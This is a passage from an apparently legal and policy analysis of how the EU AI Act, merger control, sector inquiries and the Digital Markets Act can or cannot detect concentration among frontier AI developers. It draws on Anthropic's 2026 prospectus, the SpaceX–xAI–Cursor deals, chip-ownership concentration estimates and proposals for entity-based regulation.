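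The main defence of the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. On this view, the legislators could not have let the Commission inspect a member state's intelligence models. Recital 24 adds that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force and other military activities. A practical argument is that a file in Brussels on what every member state's military models can do would be a prime target for foreign spies.

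Critics reply that the treaty does not require such a broad exclusion. The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a civil-society paper that called for clearer limits. The final text adds national security, a term that has no common definition among the member states. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will stretch the term to cover matters such as border management.

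The EU's Court of Justice has limited national security claims in cases about personal data, the best known being *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned national laws that required telecommunications companies to keep customer data. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. The Court also distinguished threats to national security, which are serious and specific, from the general risk of crime and disorder.

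Article 2(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou argues that this conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. The comparison with that case law is strongest where a member state orders a private developer to hand over a frontier model, because this closely resembles ordering a telecommunications company to hand over data.

The reasoning in the data cases probably applies only in part to the AI Act. There, EU law already regulated what the companies did, and governments argued that the treaty placed their demands outside EU law. In the AI Act, legislators chose to exclude certain systems, and they are generally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. A court could read "exclusively" strictly and stop a government from presenting ordinary policing as national security. It would find it much harder to give the AI Office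 powers over a system that an intelligence agency actually uses only for its own work.

The Court requires security exceptions to be read strictly. This supports the literal reading of Article 2(3), under which the clause on military and security purposes exempts AI systems but not the models they are built on.

Narrowing the Act's national security exclusion would help the Office learn mainly about models held or directed by European governments. Article 4(2) of the treaty protects only member states, and the exclusion was not the reason the American decisions of 2026 were hidden. Even if the Court struck it down, an American agency could still examine an unreleased model in secret, and the developer would have no clear duty to tell the Office.

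## Who owns and supplies the developers: competition law and company records

The AI Office has no clear right to ask a developer who its shareholders are or what it has promised its cloud provider, but competition officials elsewhere in the Commission often have one. To see market concentration, they need to know which shareholders can outvote the others, which companies depend on another's chips and how large each company is compared with its rivals. The EU gave them powers to find this out, but each power applies only under certain conditions, and several of the most important relationships in AI don't meet them.

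### Merger control

The EU's Merger Regulation applies when one company gains lasting control of another, meaning decisive influence over it, and their turnover is high enough. Under the main test, the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A set of lower thresholds covers some deals that affect at least three member states. The companies must notify the Commission and wait for its approval before they close the deal.

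Officials learn far more about ownership from a merger notification than from anything a provider sends under Chapter V. The companies have to explain who controls them, estimate their market shares and hand over board papers that analyse the deal. Officials can also question rivals, suppliers and customers, and they get all this information before the deal takes effect.

Whether a deal counts as a merger depends largely on whether the buyer gains lasting "control". In 2024 the Commission examined Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and concluded that it had no merger to review because Microsoft had not gained such control. A deal can also go unreviewed because turnover is too low, and a laboratory can have a rare capability years before it has €250 million in European sales. That same year, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, and licensed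 its technology. The Commission regarded this as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger a review. Member states had asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice limited such referrals.

In December 2024 the Commission cleared chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai under EU merger rules. Run:ai's software divides work among AI chips. The Commission could review the deal only because Italy, which had the power to review it under Italian law, had referred it.

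### Sector inquiries and information requests

The Commission enforces the EU's bans on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position under Regulation 1/2003. Article 17 lets it investigate a whole sector, or one type of agreement across several sectors, if circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted. It doesn't have to suspect any particular company. Article 18 lets it demand the information it needs from any business, and it can fine a business up to 1% of turnover for a misleading answer.

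Requests for information in a sector inquiry, unlike the AI Office's, aren't limited to providers. In an inquiry into computing power for AI, the Commission could ask Nvidia which customers get its newest chips first, Amazon whether its contracts restrict a developer's use of other clouds, and investors what rights came with their shares. Of the EU's existing powers, sector inquiries seem best suited to establishing who owns and supplies the developers.

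Inquiries are slow, though, and the Commission's inquiry into internet-connected consumer devices took 18 months, from July 2020 to January 2022. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year, so the industry would change substantially before a similar inquiry finished. An inquiry also produces only a snapshot, so officials would have to repeat it to see a trend.

The Commission has come close to investigating AI partnerships in general. In January 2024 it invited comments on competition in generative AI and sent questions to several large technology companies. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the Commission was asking about exclusivity clauses in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. It published a policy brief in September but did not open a sector inquiry. In December 2025 it opened a case on whether Meta was shutting rival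 AI assistants out of WhatsApp. That case concerns access to customers rather than who has the best model. It is unconfirmed whether any EU investigation open in December 2026 covers AI partnerships in general or treats frontier models as a market.

American officials have gone further. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lina Khan opened an inquiry into cloud companies' investments in AI developers when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority. In November 2026, Khan said such stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

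### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places permanent duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need in order to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a company that misses these thresholds, after a market investigation. The AI Act's criterion for a model's reach also uses the figure of 10,000 business users.

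It has now done so for cloud computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure did not meet the numerical criteria, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), which reported the Commission's preliminary finding in June. The Commission still designated them on 8 December 2026. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it did so because they are the EU's two largest cloud providers, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and their customers find it hard to leave. It adds that heavy investment in AI services reinforces their position.

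Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the DMA. They must let customers move their data and switch between software services, and a gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A further investigation into whether the DMA suits cloud computing is still open.

The designation is the closest the EU has come to officially finding that an input to frontier AI is concentrated. However, it covers cloud services in general, so an online shop's servers count towards it just as a training cluster does. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else but is not among the designated cloud providers.

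Article 14 of the DMA may be more useful for detection. It requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission in advance when they plan to take over another digital company, however small the target's turnover. A gatekeeper buying a developer like Inflection would have to report it. But Article 14 uses merger law's definition of a takeover, which excludes large stakes without control, such as those the cloud companies hold in Anthropic.

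### Anthropic's filing beside the AI Act

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its finances, owners and main risks, so anyone can now read more about Anthropic's business than the AI Office could readily demand.

Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it may convert them only while it owns no more than 12%. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the offering price. Earlier backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have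 billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

The size of each stake in Anthropic is a poor guide to who controls the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

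The contracts matter at least as much as the shares. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Those commitments average about $1.4 billion a month to Google and $0.9 billion to Amazon. The DMA's switching rules may make it easier for Anthropic to move its work, but it may still owe those payments.

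Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic, also resell Claude. Sales through their cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $14.6 billion. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement gives these companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

The table compares these disclosures with what Anthropic must report under the AI Act and, as a signatory, under the Code of Practice. The revenue, spending and customer figures come from the version of the filing analysed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

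| Subject | Disclosed to investors by November 2026 | Reported under the AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | None, unless the Commission is calculating a fine |
| Future spending | About $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure | None |
| Owners | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, without votes | None, unless concentration of power counts as a systemic risk |
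| Control | Founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors | Who is responsible for risk inside the company |
| Suppliers | Minimum payments to Google and Amazon | Types of chip and chip-days for each model, on request |
| Customers | About 250 that each bring in over $10 million a year | Distribution channels, on request, without sales figures |
| AI's effect on its own research | A warning that AI may "imminently" accelerate progress dramatically | How Anthropic uses each reported model to develop others |
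| Training compute of each model | Not a standard item in a prospectus | Two significant figures |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not a standard item in a prospectus | All results relevant to systemic risk |

The two sets of records are nearly complementary. An official who had both could see that a developer's best model was pulling ahead, that the developer had bought the computing power to extend its lead, and which companies could cut off that computing power. Hacker and colleagues call for stronger coordination between the EU's regulatory regimes, and combining these records would be an easy place to start. Competition staff may not be free to reuse what the AI Office collects, but the Office can read published company documents such as prospectuses.

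Merger law would still be hard to apply to Anthropic. Amazon and Google have no votes and the founders hold a majority, so neither investor looks like a controlling owner. The Commission accepts that a company can gain control through a stake combined with heavy economic dependence, and $231 billion of promised payments certainly shows heavy dependence. But Anthropic depends on two competing investors, so it is hard to argue that either has decisive influence alone.

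Securities filings are a limited source because they exist only for companies that sell securities to the public. Outsiders learned the exact size of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic only with its offering, after the two companies had been investing for three years. A developer that stays private, or that its state finances directly, may never publish anything comparable. Companies also write prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits as well as to inform investors, so a long list of risks is weak evidence that any one of them is likely.

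### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

The developer xAI has been part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026, as International Business Times UK reported in November. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a tool for writing code, and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com.

Neither purchase changed the training compute of any existing model. If xAI had notified the Commission in January of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that figure and, quite possibly, the provider's legal name would still have been correct in March. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it should update its Framework if the new owner changes who is responsible for risk, but it would not have to report the takeover itself.

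A change of owner can also affect who gets access to AI, and on what terms, even if no one trains a new model. Before its sale, Cursor let programmers choose among several developers' models. The owner of one of those developers now owns Cursor and can decide which models it offers and recommends.

SpaceX also supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice. That payment is larger than Anthropic's average minimum payment to Amazon, which Anthropic calls its primary cloud provider. SpaceX, as xAI's parent, could therefore take a large block of computing power away from a competitor within three months, although losing $15 billion a year is a strong reason not to. These terms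 became public five months before Anthropic published its prospectus, because SpaceX was preparing its own share offering.

It is unconfirmed whether the companies notified either purchase to the Commission as a merger. If Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, EU law would treat their combination as a reorganisation within one group, with no change of control to review. Cursor is different because SpaceX bought it from other owners, but the Commission would review that deal only if Cursor's sales were high enough.

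A concentration index can rise sharply when two developers come under one owner. Suppose five developers each hold 20% of the computing power used for frontier training, giving an HHI of 2,000. If the owner of one buys another, the HHI rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. An official working only from the names and compute figures in the AI Act notifications would still calculate 2,000.

### Who owns the chips

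The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using sales estimates, company accounts and its own study of large data centres. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds around 25% of all computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of it from chips that Google designed itself.

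These two figures give rough limits on the HHI if we assume that Google's share of past sales equals its share of ownership at the end of 2025, and that many small owners hold the 29% outside the five companies. The four companies other than Google then hold 46% between them.

- The index is lowest if the four are equal, with 11.5% each: 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154.
- It is highest if one of them matches Google and another has nearly all the rest: 25² + 25² + 21² = 1,691.

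Ownership of chips was therefore about as concentrated as if six to nine companies had held equal shares. If a single outsider held 10%, the index would be about 100 points higher. Under its 2004 merger guidelines, the Commission is concerned about an index in this range mainly when a merger would add at least 250 points, so chip ownership looks moderately concentrated and not close to a monopoly.

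That result needs careful interpretation because owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, and it attributes rented computing power to the cloud company. Suppose Google owns 25% but rents a fifth of that share to one developer that has no other chips. Google contributes 25² = 625 points to the index if it measures ownership, while Google and the developer together contribute 20² + 5² = 425 if it measures use. The figure for use is the right one for assessing who can train a large model this month, and the figure for ownership is the right one for assessing who could stop somebody else from doing so.

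Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began to fill this gap in September with estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a company's share of the world's chips may be a poor guide to its share of frontier training.

Concentration by country is much higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those two shares alone give an index of 72² + 10² = 5,284, which is higher than if two countries each held half. A government can regulate the data centres on its territory even though it doesn't own them.

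All these figures are estimates. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and companies have installed many more chips since then. The Commission could replace the estimates with company records if it opened a sector inquiry. Until it does, a private research group probably offers better public evidence of who holds AI computing power than any EU authority.

### Regulating companies instead of models

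A law that starts from models will tend to miss ownership and computing power, which are features of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that legislators start from the company. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

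They first argue that training compute is a weak test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Such models also improve when they have more computing power while answering, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Legislators who want to count training compute must also settle questions such as how to treat failed runs and models that keep learning after release.

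Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. It might also use a model to make money on financial markets, where the risk also depends on the developer's staff, strategies and other software. They compare AI developers to banks. American law often regulates banks as institutions because financial products change quickly, whereas medicines change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

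Regular disclosure is the most useful part of the proposal for detecting concentration. A covered company would report at fixed intervals on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using. Nobody would have to decide whether a model was new or on the market, so the dispute over internal models would largely disappear.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice. Such a test would treat SpaceX and xAI as one group. To apply it, officials would have to know who owns each company.

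They take another objection more seriously: a high spending threshold would leave out companies far behind the frontier, and dangerous capabilities may spread to those companies. They admit they have no very good answer to this. The objection has less force here, since capability that has spread widely is by definition not concentrated. Anyone looking for concentration should worry instead about a small company that reaches the frontier cheaply.

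New York's RAISE Act takes a related approach. New York was one of three American states that had passed frontier safety laws by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy organisation. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November. The revenue condition applies in addition to an assessment of models, because the law covers only frontier developers. New York has opened a register for these companies, but it is unconfirmed whether they must name their owners in it.

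Four imaginary companies show how differently the triggers work.

| Company | EU: model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on AI research | New York: frontier developer with revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model worldwide; spends $8 billion on research; earns $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Uses a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model only for its own research; spends $3 billion; earns nothing | Disputed | Covered | Not covered |
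| Sells a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the EU; spends $200 million; earns $50 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Owns a fifth of the world's AI chips but develops no models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending trigger covers the secretive laboratory in the second row, the company most likely to build a lead unnoticed. A revenue trigger misses it, because a developer that keeps its best model for internal use may have little to sell. Neither covers the efficient newcomer in the third row, and no trigger covers the chip owner, on which the other companies may all depend.

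Like the compute threshold, a spending threshold doesn't rank the developers above it, so one that spends $1.1 billion and one that spends $50 billion would both be "covered". The EU would learn the amounts, or who the developers' shareholders, cloud suppliers and exclusive customers were, only if the law required developers to report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what covered developers would have to do.

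### A lead that breaks no competition rule

Competition law responds to mergers, agreements and conduct on markets, so it doesn't cover everything that the AI Act misses. A company may become far more capable by its own efforts without giving officials any of these to act on. EU law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, but having one is lawful.

The developer may not even look dominant. The Commission's guidance treats dominance as unlikely below a market share of 40%. A company with 30% of sales could have a model two years ahead of everyone else's and use it only for internal research, which would leave its market share unchanged.

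This is roughly how some developers hope to grow. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo notes that the November version added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. If one developer reached that point well before the others, it could extend its lead without buying a competitor, signing an exclusive contract or mistreating a customer.

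Many competition lawyers would see nothing wrong with a developer getting ahead through better research. Companies invest in better products because they expect to profit from being ahead, and an authority that treated every lead as an offence would discourage that investment. This is a good reason not to punish a lead, but it isn't a reason for officials to remain unaware of one. The Commission could use a sector inquiry, which accuses nobody, to ask every large developer how much of its research AI now does and how much computing power it has reserved. But Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003 requires some sign that competition may be restricted, and a company that is ahead because of better research would reply that its lead is the result of competition.
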